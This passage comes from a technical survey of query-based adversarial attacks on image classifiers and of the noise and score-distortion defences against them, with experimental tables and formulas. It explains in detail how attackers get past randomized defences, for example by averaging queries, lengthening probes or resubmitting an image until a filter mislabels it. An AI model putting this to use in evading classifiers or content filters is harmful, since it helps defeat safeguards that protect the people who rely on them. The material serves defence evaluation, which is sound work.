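The search returns the upper end of the last interval. After a wrong first answer it returns 0.516, because it has discarded the half that contains the boundary and never rechecks it. After a wrong second answer it returns 0.25, where the classifier normally gives the true class, so the attacker no longer has an adversarial example. A wrong sixth answer would have changed the result only slightly, from 0.313 to 0.297.

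A misplaced point also disrupts the next step. If $x_t$ is too far from the boundary, all the small probes around it get the same label and provide no information about direction. Sign-OPT has the same problem when its stored distance is much too long, because every new direction then seems to be an improvement.

The frequency of wrong early answers depends on the noise. If the classifier replaces labels at random, any answer in the search can be wrong. At HopSkipJump's default precision, each binary search on MNIST takes 15 queries. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, 54% of searches would contain at least one wrong answer.

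Input noise is kinder to the search. Only the part of the noise that crosses the boundary can change the label, and for a flat boundary this part has standard deviation $\nu$ however many pixels there are. An image at distance $\ell$ from the boundary therefore gets the label of the other side with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\ell}{\nu}\right)$$

With $\nu = 0.01$, the probability of a wrong answer is 16% at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary and practically zero at 0.1. The early midpoints are usually far from the boundary, so most wrong answers come late and shift the result only slightly.

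Noise affects the probes more. In the Sign-OPT example, the queried point is about 0.010 past the boundary, so the answer is wrong 16% of the time. If the change of direction had been 0.01 instead of 0.1, the answer would be wrong 46% of the time. The less a new direction changes the distance to the boundary, the more easily noise reverses the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for hidden-layer noise by treating the margin as linear.

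HopSkipJump's published probe is even shorter, with a length $\delta$ equal to the current distance to the original image divided by $d$. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 1, $\delta$ is 0.0003, and the probe typically moves the image only about 0.000006 perpendicular to the boundary. Input noise of 0.01 moves it about 1,700 times as far in that direction. In the linear model, 49.98% of the labels are then wrong, and the attacker would need about 2.9 million times as many probes to get as good an estimate as without the noise.

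Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's search became unstable against a defence that classifies many random points around each image and takes a vote. They fixed this by stopping the search earlier, at a threshold of 0.01. With 2,000 queries per image, the attack then succeeded on 93% of MNIST images within a Euclidean distance of 3. This was an easier test than fresh noise on every query, because the vote removes most of the randomness except very close to the boundary.

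### Input noise and hidden-layer noise in experiments

The main label-only experiments with small noise predate the 2026 measurements of score-based attacks. Byun and colleagues ran four attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a Euclidean limit of 1 and up to 10,000 queries. They also ran three of the four on 250 ImageNet images, with a limit of 5 and up to 20,000 queries. The fourth, GeoDA, estimates the boundary's direction by treating the boundary as locally flat. The table gives success rates.

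| Attack | CIFAR-10: no noise | $\nu = 0.001$ | $\nu = 0.01$ | ImageNet: no noise | $\nu = 0.001$ | $\nu = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% | – | – | – |
| Sign-OPT | 91.2% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| GeoDA | 76.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

Noise of 0.001, which barely affects honest users, stopped Sign-OPT and GeoDA. On ImageNet with $\nu = 0.01$, Sign-OPT's average distance from the original image grew from 41 after 5,000 queries to 88 after 20,000, compared with 2.4 without noise.

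It is surprising that HopSkipJump held up well at $\nu = 0.001$ on CIFAR-10, because the published probe size would make its labels nearly random there too. Byun and colleagues ran a library version, which may use larger probes. The attack may also make some progress without a good gradient estimate, as the Boundary Attack does.

The noise changes the predicted label far more often for the attacker than for honest users. Averaged over the four attacks, it changed the label of 22% of the attacker's queries at $\nu = 0.001$, roughly 100 times the rate for ordinary images, and 25% at $\nu = 0.01$, roughly 12 times the rate for ordinary images.

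Byun and colleagues also let HopSkipJump repeat each query and take the most common label. These are its success rates on CIFAR-10 at $\nu = 0.01$:

| Total queries | No repeats | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 votes) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 votes) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 votes) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 votes) |

They conclude that voting is worse at the same query budget, but their figures support this only for small budgets. With 100,000 queries or more, voting does better, though even 200,000 queries give about half the success rate that 10,000 give without noise. Ten votes didn't help Sign-OPT or GeoDA at all.

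The noise also changed the label on more queries as the number of votes increased, from 19% without repeats to 41% with 20 votes. The more likely explanation seems to be that voting helped the attack stay close to the boundary, where labels are least stable, though Byun and colleagues see the increase as further evidence that averaging fails.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SignFlip, which repeatedly shrinks the change to the image and flips some of its signs at random. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and report how many the classifier still got right after the attack:

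| Defence | ResNet-50: ordinary accuracy | Under SignFlip | VGG19: ordinary accuracy | Under SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.66% | 20.5% | 96.28% | 6.4% |
| Input noise | 93.52% | 85.5% | 93.42% | 86.0% |
| Hidden-layer noise | 92.10% | 82.5% | 93.48% | 76.5% |

Input noise did better than hidden-layer noise on both networks. On VGG19, where the two reduced accuracy by about the same amount, this reverses the result for score-based attacks, so hidden-layer noise isn't the better defense against every attack. Nguyen and colleagues also found RayS more effective than the score-based attacks they tried, even against noisy networks. One reason may be that RayS, like SignHunter, makes its largest changes first.

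### PopSkipJump and the cost of noisy labels

The attacks in these experiments, apart from the voting, assumed that labels were exact. PopSkipJump, by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, is a version of HopSkipJump that expects random answers. It models the chance of a wrong class at position $t$ on the search line as

$$q(t) = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-4s(t - z)}}$$

where $z$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ is how sharply the labels change there, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate far from the boundary. The attacker starts with a grid of possible values, all equally likely. After each answer they use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities, then query the point whose answer should tell them most about the three unknowns. One wrong answer makes the true position less likely but doesn't rule it out, so later answers can correct the mistake. The search stops when ten more queries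 would save fewer than ten probes in the gradient step.

PopSkipJump then uses the estimated noise to calculate how many probes it needs for the same expected cosine that HopSkipJump would get from exact labels. With background errors alone, it needs $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many probes, or 1.23 times for 5% errors and 1.56 times for 10%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on 500 MNIST images by replacing a share of the labels with other labels chosen at random. The table shows how much each attack's median distance grew compared with its result without noise.

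| | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, 3 votes | Boundary Attack | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of labels replaced | 3.5 times | 1.3 times | 34 times | 1.05 times |
| 10% of labels replaced | 6.0 times | 2.2 times | 34 times | 1.08 times |
| Median queries at 10% | 13,108 | 40,813 | 27,551 | 17,931 |

Without noise, PopSkipJump used 14,270 queries, 11% more than HopSkipJump. With 5% of labels replaced, it used 17,856, about as many as with 10%, probably because the implementation considered only two values of $\epsilon$.

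Input noise, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network) and random cropping require more queries, because they blur the boundary itself. PopSkipJump partly offsets this by using much larger probes. On CIFAR-10 their length is 0.185 times the distance to the original, nearly 570 times HopSkipJump's published value. For an image at a distance of 1 and $\nu = 0.01$, the linear model then predicts that the attack needs about 10 times as many probes as without noise, instead of 2.9 million times as many. At a distance of 0.2 the factor is about 225, because the probes shrink with the distance and the noise doesn't.

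This helps to reconcile two of the paper's claims. The first is that randomized defences offer almost no extra robustness, since PopSkipJump eventually gets as close to the original image as HopSkipJump does on the network without noise. The second is that the attack can need orders of magnitude more queries, up to about a million at high noise levels, which matters to a defender whose service limits queries. For an attacker with enough queries, noise mostly delays the attack. The final image needs to go only slightly past the boundary to be reliable. With $\nu = 0.01$, an extra distance of 0.023 makes the classifier get it wrong 99% of the time.

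### Defences that never change the label

A label-only attacker chooses each query based on the labels received so far. If a defence changes the scores but leaves every input's label unchanged, the attacker receives the same labels, sends the same queries and ends with the same image as without the defence. The random logit scaling of Dashtbani and colleagues and the deterministic defence of Javeri and colleagues both preserve the top label, so neither can slow such an attack.

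Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this for Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a defence that alters the logits to mislead score-based attacks while preserving the prediction. Under the SignFlip attack, ResNet-50's accuracy was 20.4% with the defence and 20.5% without it, while VGG19's was 5.7% with it and 6.4% without it.

A label-preserving defence can at most make the scores useless, and the attacker can then switch to labels, perhaps with little loss. In 2019, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images, using 1,000 queries per image. Against random logit scaling with the wide range, the Square attack succeeded on 43.1% of CIFAR-10 images with ten times as many queries and a larger perturbation limit. The two experiments used different networks, but an attacker facing scaled logits might do better to ignore the scores.

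## Averaging, larger probes and attacks that need no estimate

An attacker who receives noisy scores can repeat each query and average the answers, or move the two queries of a pair further apart, instead of switching to an attack that uses only labels. Papers on noise defences disagree about how much these methods help, largely because they give the attacker different query budgets, probe sizes and loss functions.

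### What averaging costs

If the attacker sends each input $M$ times and takes the mean answer, the variance of output noise falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/M$. The flip probability of a central difference becomes

$$P_{\text{flip}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2M}\,\mu|g|}{\sigma}\right)$$

A standard Gaussian variable falls below −1.645 with probability 5%, so a 5% flip rate requires

$$M \approx 1.35\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu|g|}\right)^2$$

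repeats at each of the two points. For the two-input classifier with $\sigma = 0.001$, this gives:

| Probe size $\mu$ | Repeats, slope 0.470 | Repeats, slope 0.235 | Repeats, slope 0.0047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 613 | 2,450 | 6.1 million |
| 0.001 | 7 | 25 | 61,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 613 |

At ZOO's probe size of 0.0001, the attacker needs 1,226 queries to get the sign of one slope. Making the probe ten times longer has the same effect as a hundred times as many repeats and takes no extra queries, if the margin stays close to linear over that distance. The last column is for a slope a hundredth the size of the largest one. An attacker who probes pixels one at a time will meet many slopes this small, and averaging can't recover their signs in a reasonable number of queries unless the probe is long.

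### How far a longer probe helps

Longer probes eventually fail because of curvature. Curvature hardly matters in the two-input classifier, where the Taylor error at $\mu = 0.01$ is only 0.00001, but real networks are less smooth. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues described earlier, a probe of 0.01 let NES overcome input noise of the same size on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, NES failed more often with a probe of 0.05 than with one of 0.01. On Inception v3, a Gaussian probe of 0.05 per component has a Euclidean length of about 26, which is as long as the largest change the attack limit allows. The attacker therefore measures an average slope over a distance as large as the region they may search.

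Within that limit, a longer probe can help an attack much more than averaging. Qin and colleagues tested averaging with $\nu = 0.02$ and a probe of only 0.001. With ten repeats and ten times the budget, the success rate of NES on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.6% to 65.8%, and successful attacks took 5,763 queries on average instead of 1,448. In another experiment with the same noise, where they chose the best probe size and up to ten repeats for each attack, NES succeeded on 95.0% of images with an average of 843 queries. On ImageNet, ten repeats and the larger budget raised its success rate from 23.8% to 30.9%, while the tuned attack reached 75.5%.

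The networks in the two experiments may differ, so the probe may not explain the whole gap, but the linear model predicts a gap in this direction. For a forward difference with $\nu = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.001$, noise flips 49% of comparisons. Averaging ten repeats reduces this to 46%, and a tenfold longer probe reduces it to 39%.

### Repeats or new directions

An NES attacker already averages, because each step combines many random directions. Repeating queries leaves fewer directions for the same number of queries. Suppose the attacker spends $N$ queries on a step and repeats each one $M$ times, which leaves $q = N/(2M)$ directions. With directions of $\pm 1$ and output noise, the variance of one component of the estimate is approximately

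$$\frac{1}{q}\left(\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 M}\right) = \frac{2}{N}\left(M\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\right)$$

The noise term on the right doesn't depend on $M$. A new direction averages out the noise as well as a repeat does and, unlike a repeat, also reduces the interference between pixels. For a fixed number of queries per step, $M = 1$ is therefore always best. The difference is small when noise dominates. For example, with mirrored pairs at $\nu = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.001$, ten repeats increase the variance by about 4%.

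In a search attack, the attacker keeps or rejects each proposed change based on a single comparison. Suppose 5% of the proposed changes lower the margin by some amount, the rest raise it by the same amount, and noise makes 30% of the decisions wrong. The attacker wants to lower the margin, but the search then raises it on average, and more proposals raise it further. If the noise is Gaussian, averaging ten repeats of each query would reduce the share of wrong decisions to 4.9%, just low enough for the search to lower the margin on average.

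Averaging repeated queries also helps the Square attack, which compares each new answer with the lowest one so far. After 1,000 single queries of images with the same true margin, the lowest answer is about 3.2 noise standard deviations below that margin. A change that lowers the true margin by one standard deviation then has less than a 2% chance of giving a lower answer. If the attacker uses the 1,000 queries on 100 images with ten repeats each, the lowest average is only about 0.8 standard deviations below the true margin, and the same change gives a lower average about three times in four.

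This advantage depends on the stored record or on a shortage of good proposals. If half of the proposals are good and the attacker queries the current image again for every comparison, repeats give no advantage under the linear model, because $M$ repeats increase the progress per proposal, accepted or rejected, by at most a factor of $\sqrt{M}$ but require $M$ times as many queries.

Qin and colleagues tested the attacks with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries and $\nu = 0.02$. They used $\mu = 0.001$ for the gradient estimators and squares of size 0.1 for Square. The table gives success rates, converted from their failure rates.

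| Attack | CIFAR-10: no repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | ImageNet: no repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 50.7% | 55.2% | 57.9% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Bandit | 30.4% | 41.8% | 45.7% | 39.6% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| SimBA | 35.0% | 53.3% | 60.4% | 10.9% | 12.2% | 13.1% |
| SignHunter | 63.3% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.8% | 54.4% | 56.9% |
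| Square | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| ECO | 28.0% | 23.9% | 20.7% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |

Square, SignHunter and SimBA gained from repeats on both datasets. Bandit gained too, although it estimates a gradient. It updates its guess after every pair of queries, so one bad comparison has an immediate effect, much as it would in a search attack. But ECO, a search attack that flips the signs of whole blocks of pixels, did worse with repeats. It measures many blocks before choosing which to flip, so it may have run out of queries.

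With repeats, NES and ZO-signSGD did slightly worse on ImageNet, as expected from the formula, but slightly better on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the ImageNet result to repeats leaving fewer steps, which implies that each step used the same number of directions but more queries. Spending more queries per step can help an attacker who takes fixed steps under a limit on the total change. With steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05, a pixel whose estimated sign is almost random reaches the edge of its range in about 25 steps, and the projection then discards part of the progress from earlier steps. Fewer, more accurate steps lose less this way. Using the extra queries for new directions would also make the steps more accurate, and would do at least as well as repeats.

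Byun and colleagues mention another standard remedy for noise in a search, which is to accept a change only if it beats the best result so far by some threshold. They tested averaging but not thresholds. A threshold makes false acceptances rarer without extra queries, but the search misses small improvements.

### Why averaging seemed not to help ZOO

Khan and colleagues attacked their output-noise defence with a version of ZOO that averaged 10, 50 or 100 answers per query and ran for twice as many iterations. Its success rate didn't improve. They suggest that averaging can't work because the logarithm in ZOO's loss biases the estimate, but, as shown earlier, this bias is too small to explain the failure.

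The probe size is a better explanation. A hundred repeats reduce the noise tenfold, which is far too little for a typical pixel at $\mu = 0.0001$. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and a slope of 0.0047, noise would still flip 49.7% of the signs after 100 repeats. Khan and colleagues showed that this much averaging fails at this probe size. They didn't test probing at 0.001 or 0.01, which would take fewer queries than averaging.

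### The term that averaging leaves in Qin's theorem

Qin and colleagues also make a theoretical case that averaging has limited value. Their Theorem 2 bounds the average squared slope of the blurred margin at the points an attack visits, when the attacker repeats each query $M$ times. With a constant step size $\eta$ and $n$ steps, the bound is $L_0R/(n\eta) + \eta C$, where

$$C = L_0^2L_1d^2\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2M}\right) + \frac{\nu^2L_0L_1^2}{\mu}\,d^{5/2} + \frac{\nu^4L_1^3(M+1)}{2\mu^2M}\,d^3$$

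As before, $L_0$ limits how fast the margin changes, $R$ is the largest allowed perturbation and $d$ is the number of components. $L_1$ limits how fast the gradient changes. More repeats shrink the noise in the first term, but the last term never falls below $\nu^4L_1^3d^3/(2\mu^2)$. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging can improve an attack only to a limited extent, especially when $\nu/\mu$ is large.

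The leftover term is multiplied by the step size, so an attacker can make the whole bound on their error as small as they like by taking more, smaller steps.

The leftover term also comes from the proof and not from the noise. With unlimited repeats, the attacker gets exact values of $L_\nu$, the margin averaged over the defender's noise. An average of shifted copies of the margin can't change faster than the margin itself, so $L_0$ limits $L_\nu$ too. A forward difference of $L_\nu$ along $u$ is then at most $L_0\lVert u \rVert$, and multiplying it by $u$ gives an estimate no longer than $L_0\lVert u \rVert^2$. For a Gaussian direction, the average of $\lVert u \rVert^4$ is $d(d+2)$. Putting this into the usual argument for gradient descent gives

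$$C \le \tfrac{1}{2}L_0^2L_1\,d(d+2)$$

which contains no $\nu$. Under the same assumptions, then, an attacker with unlimited repeats has the same guarantee against the averaged classifier as they would against a classifier without noise. The cost of the repeats remains, and it is the real obstacle.

### The 2026 results for the Square attack

In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging by running the Square attack for 1,000 iterations on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. They sent each query once, five times or ten times, so the query budget grew from 1,000 to 10,000. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment of theirs, apparently with the same attack and network, in which the attacker used 10,000 queries without repeating any.

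| Defence | No repeats, 1,000 queries | 5 repeats, 5,000 queries | 10 repeats, 10,000 queries | No repeats, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.76% | 77.36% | 82.70% | 86.39% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.01% | 67.19% | 74.17% | 73.59% |
| Hidden-layer noise | 58.90% | 66.81% | 71.59% | 68.95% |
| Logit noise | 56.51% | 66.41% | 69.91% | 67.05% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 50.50% | 55.48% | 56.41% |
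| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 41.22% | 42.53% | 46.17% |

The larger query budget could explain most of the gain from averaging, which in the first three columns looks large against input noise and moderate against scaling. Using 10,000 single queries worked about as well as repeating 1,000 queries ten times. This comparison is rough because the two experiments gave different results even where they should match. With 1,000 single queries against input noise of 0.01, the result was 56.76% in the first experiment and 76.10% in the second.

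More repeats helped at first. With 25 repeats, Square succeeded on 96.97% of images against input noise of 0.01, but the rate fell to 92.79% with 50 repeats and 83.69% with 100. Dashtbani and colleagues limited every evaluation to 10,000 queries, which would explain the fall, because 100 repeats leave only 100 candidate images and Square needs about 115 on average even without a defence. Scaling between 0.5 and 10 was a more effective defence, with Square succeeding on 62.45%, 72.20% and 74.07% of images at 25, 50 and 100 repeats.

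How well random scaling resists averaging depends partly on which quantity the attacker averages. Suppose the top two classes differ by 2 logits in one image and 1.5 in another, with negligible scores for all other classes. If the attacker averages the returned logit margins, about 20 repeats per image rank the two correctly 95% of the time, whichever range the factors come from. Averaging the probability margins instead takes about 140 repeats with factors up to 10 and about 17,000 with factors up to 1,000. Large factors push the probability margin to almost exactly 1 for both images, so only the rare small factors help tell them apart. If the returned scores have enough digits, the attacker can take logarithms before averaging, or avoid averaging by using ratios of log-probability gaps. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that enough repeats could remove the randomness, but argue that this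 makes the attack more expensive and easier to detect.

### The average answer comes from a smoothed classifier

Averaging over input noise gives $L_\nu$, the margin averaged over nearby inputs, and doesn't recover the original classifier however many queries the attacker makes. Byun and colleagues argue that this limits averaging attacks, because a network is nonlinear and its average output over those inputs differs from its output at the unperturbed input.

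Their first example is $F(x) = x^\top x$, the sum of the squared components. At $x = 0$ the function is zero, but with noise its average is $d\nu^2$, which is about 15 for a 224 × 224 colour image and $\nu = 0.01$. The noise adds the same offset at every other point, where the average is $x^\top x + d\nu^2$. The offset therefore cancels when the attacker subtracts two answers, and the estimated gradient is exactly right.

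Their second example is one unit of a neural network, $\max(0, wx + b)$. Noise rounds off its kink, and the slope of the average is

$$w\,\Phi\left(\frac{wx + b}{|w|\nu}\right)$$

This slope always has the same sign as $w$. Just below the kink, where the original unit has zero slope, the attacker can still use the averaged unit's slope to find which way to go. Smoothing can hide or even reverse a slope if the function has ripples about as wide as the noise, but that doesn't happen in either of these examples.

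An NES attacker already smooths the function, because their Gaussian probe blurs the margin with a standard deviation of $\mu$ per component. The defender's noise increases the total blur to $\sqrt{\mu^2 + \nu^2}$. When $\mu$ and $\nu$ are both 0.01, the blur grows from 0.01 to 0.014.

The smoothed classifier may also be the one the attacker needs to fool. The deployed classifier adds noise, so an image that fools only the noise-free network may still get the right label most of the time. In the linear model, an image just past the point where $L_\nu$ reaches zero gets the wrong label slightly more than half the time, and moving it a little further makes the error reliable. PopSkipJump, described in the last section, uses the same idea with labels.

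### When the attacker has the weights

An adversarial example may still exist near an input even if an attacker fails to find one by estimating gradients from differences in the classifier's outputs. One way to check is to run an attack that uses the network's weights.

Khan and colleagues tested their own defence by giving the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner the same noisy outputs that had stopped ZOO. The noise had some effect at first, but the attack overcame it by averaging over a small number of samples. Backpropagation computes all the slopes from a single forward pass, so every slope uses the same random numbers, and it doesn't divide by a small step. If the score is $p + e$ and $e$ doesn't depend on the input, the slope of $p + e$ is the slope of $p$. The logarithm reintroduces the noise, since the slope of $\log(p + e)$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p + e$, but this has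 little effect when the noise is small.

Randomness in the input takes more work, because each draw gives the gradient at a different transformed image. Athalye and colleagues use the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big]$$

where $t$ is a random transformation. The attacker samples some transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows the average.

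Often the attacker doesn't even need to average several samples at each step. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier attacks on five random defences with only one sample per step, changing the number and size of the steps instead. The earlier attack on Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding used 30,000 gradient computations, but the new one succeeded on every image with 200. Against the other four defences, it succeeded on between 96.1% and 100% of images with no more gradient computations than before. The attack averages over the randomness across its steps, just as an NES attacker can average over it equally well by sampling new directions or repeating old ones.

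Gao and colleagues also argue that a random defence loses its effect as the classifier learns to tolerate the randomness. In their example, inputs from two classes follow Gaussian distributions centred at −1 and +1, and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a mean of 1. The table shows the results of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift each input by 0.5.

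| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, original threshold | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, threshold adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise and a majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where noise seems to help until the classifier adapts to it. The last column shows that noise never helps in this example, because the noisy classifiers start with fewer correct answers. Noise affects a query attacker only by making the best shift harder to find, and the example leaves this out because it assumes the attacker already knows that shift.

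White-box results therefore warn of what could happen if the weights leak, but they don't measure how well attacks through queries work. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, add that passing the usual checks doesn't prove a defence is robust. A noisy network can show none of the five warning signs of hidden gradients, which researchers had begun to treat as a complete test, and still appear robust because the attack failed to find its gradients.

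### Transferred examples

Attackers who don't have the target's weights can train or download a similar network, compute an adversarial example on it and send that example to the target. This method takes no finite differences on the target, so there is no gradient estimate for noise in the target's answers to corrupt. Khan et al. and Byun et al. both say that their defences don't address such attacks.

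In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, changing each component by at most 4/255. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the transfer attack LGV succeeded on 90.11% of images and Square, which queries the target, on 79.04%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, LGV's success fell to 2.92% and Square's to 16.06%. Adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack, whereas noise mainly obstructs the kind that compares the target's answers. Attackers can adapt by building their examples on a hardened network, which raised success against hardened targets by an average of about 6 percentage points.

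The Subspace attack, which combines substitute networks with queries, had a success rate of 61.2% against input noise of 0.01 alone. When Byun and colleagues applied the noise to an adversarially trained network, the rate was 42.4%. Much of that came from images that the network misclassified before any attack, and without them the rate was 16.4%.

### Trying the same input again

An attacker can also submit the same input to a random classifier repeatedly until it is misclassified, which doesn't work against a deterministic one. This requires only labels and no optimisation. If the classifier labels the input correctly with probability $p$ each time, it labels it correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.99$, this falls to 37% after 100 tries and below 1% after 500. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues,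 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who ask for something until their parents give in.

They measured it on randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote. They compared this defence with a deterministic version that uses the same noise patterns every time. The random version was less robust against repeated tries at every number of copies they tested, including the 100 the defence normally uses.

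When the input noise is small, resubmitting the same image gives the attacker a real but limited advantage. With $\nu = 0.01$, an image 0.02 on the correct side of a flat boundary gets the wrong label 2.3% of the time, so about 30 tries give the attacker an even chance of at least one error. At a distance of 0.03, it takes about 510 tries. The usual Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10 perturbations is 0.5, so resubmitting spares the attacker only a small part of that distance. It matters most where one mistake is enough, for example when someone wants to get a single banned picture past a filter.

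Lucas and colleagues then fixed the random numbers in three published defences and attacked the random and fixed versions with full access to the weights. For two of them, the fixed version was about as robust as the random one. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic parts, though DiffPure's fall of 21 points with one pattern is hard to dismiss. They advise against randomness only for white-box defences and acknowledge that it helps against query attacks.

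### Query costs and noise on top of adversarial training

Defenders can reply that needing many more queries makes an attack weaker, but how much this matters depends on how the service limits its users. At the price quoted earlier, the average successful NES attack costs about 14 dollars with ten repeats (5,763 queries) and about 3.50 dollars without repeats. A determined attacker would pay the higher amount. A strict query limit or a check for suspicious queries would hinder them more, and exact repeats are easy to spot. But Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread related queries over a long period, forcing the defender to store and search a long history.

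The best practical case for noise is that it adds to defences that work differently. Qin and colleagues measured this on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05 per component, choosing the attacker's best probe size and up to ten repeats. These are success rates, converted from failure rates:

| Network | $\nu$ | Accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 74.90% | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
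| Ordinary | 0.02 | 73.00% | 75.5% | 46.4% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 0 | 61.60% | 27.6% | 58.4% | 71.1% | 84.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.05 | 58.15% | 13.6% | 19.0% | 36.8% | 61.4% |

Adding noise to the hardened network lowered accuracy by another 3.45 points and every attack success rate by between 14 and 39 points. The defender could raise $\nu$ to 0.05 because the hardened network tolerates more noise than the ordinary one. Square still succeeded on more than 60% of images. These rates apply to an attacker limited to 10,000 queries and at most ten repeats, and one with more queries could do better.

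## Deterministic distortion of the scores

An attacker can average out noise that is redrawn for each query, but not the distortion from a fixed rule that alters the scores. The operator can choose a rule that makes the estimated gradient point in the wrong direction. The rules below all keep the predicted label, so they hinder only score-based attacks.

### Reversing the slope

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, divide the range of the logit margin into intervals of width $\tau$, usually 6, and reverse the margin inside each one. If the true margin is $L$ and the midpoint of its interval is $L_{\text{mid}}$, the linear form of the defence aims to return

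$$D_{\text{linear}}(L) = L_{\text{mid}} - \alpha\,(L - L_{\text{mid}})$$

With the usual $\alpha = 1$, this is $6 - L$ for margins between 0 and 6. In the two-input classifier at $a = b = 0.5$, the logit margin $2a - b$ is 0.5 and its slope in $a$ is 2. An attacker who probes $a$ with $\mu = 0.1$ would see margins of 0.7 and 0.3 without the defence. The defence returns 5.3 and 5.7 instead, so the central difference is $(5.3 - 5.7)/0.2 = -2$, which has the correct magnitude but the wrong sign.

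The sine form, with $\alpha = 0.7$, reverses only part of each interval and has no sudden jumps. Its formula simplifies to

$$D_{\text{sine}}(L) = L + \alpha\tau\sin\left(\frac{2\pi L}{\tau}\right)$$

| True margin | Linear form returns | Sine form returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.64 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.60 |

A search attack against the linear form stalls just below a true margin of 6, where the returned margin is almost zero and every reduction in the true margin raises the returned one. Against the sine form, it stalls at a true margin of 4.28. To get a lower returned margin from there, the attacker would have to reduce the true margin by about 4.2 in a single step, almost to the decision boundary.

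The defence produces these margins by adjusting the logits in 100 small optimisation steps, which raised the time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds in a test on CIFAR-10. The steps also move the confidence towards a calibrated value, computed by dividing all the logits by a constant. The defence reduced the expected calibration error of a WideResNet-28 from 3.52% to 2.46%, but much of that improvement probably comes from the division, which an operator could use without the defence. The two aims conflict near the boundary. An image with a true margin of 0.5 should have a confidence of at most 62%, but with ten classes a margin of 5.5 forces the confidence to at least 96%, so the optimiser cannot fully meet both aims.

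On the same network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, 2,500 queries of the Square attack reduced accuracy to 0.09% without a defence, 49.15% with input noise and 80.59% with the linear form. An adversarially trained network kept 67.44%. With the linear form, accuracy fell to 81.36% in the first 100 queries and by only another 0.77 percentage points in the remaining 2,400, as one would expect from an attack that stalls in false minima.

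### Attackers who change direction

If comparisons of scores are always wrong, the attacker can reverse them and learn as much as if they were always right. The direction to move is well hidden only when the comparisons are wrong about half the time.

Chen and colleagues tested this themselves. When the Square attack always moved in the opposite direction, accuracy with the linear form fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. With the sine form, accuracy stayed at or above 76% against this attack and against one that searched in both directions. But they allowed only 100 queries, which gives an attack little opportunity to escape successive false minima. They also argue that real attackers don't know which defence they face and would have to use queries to find out.

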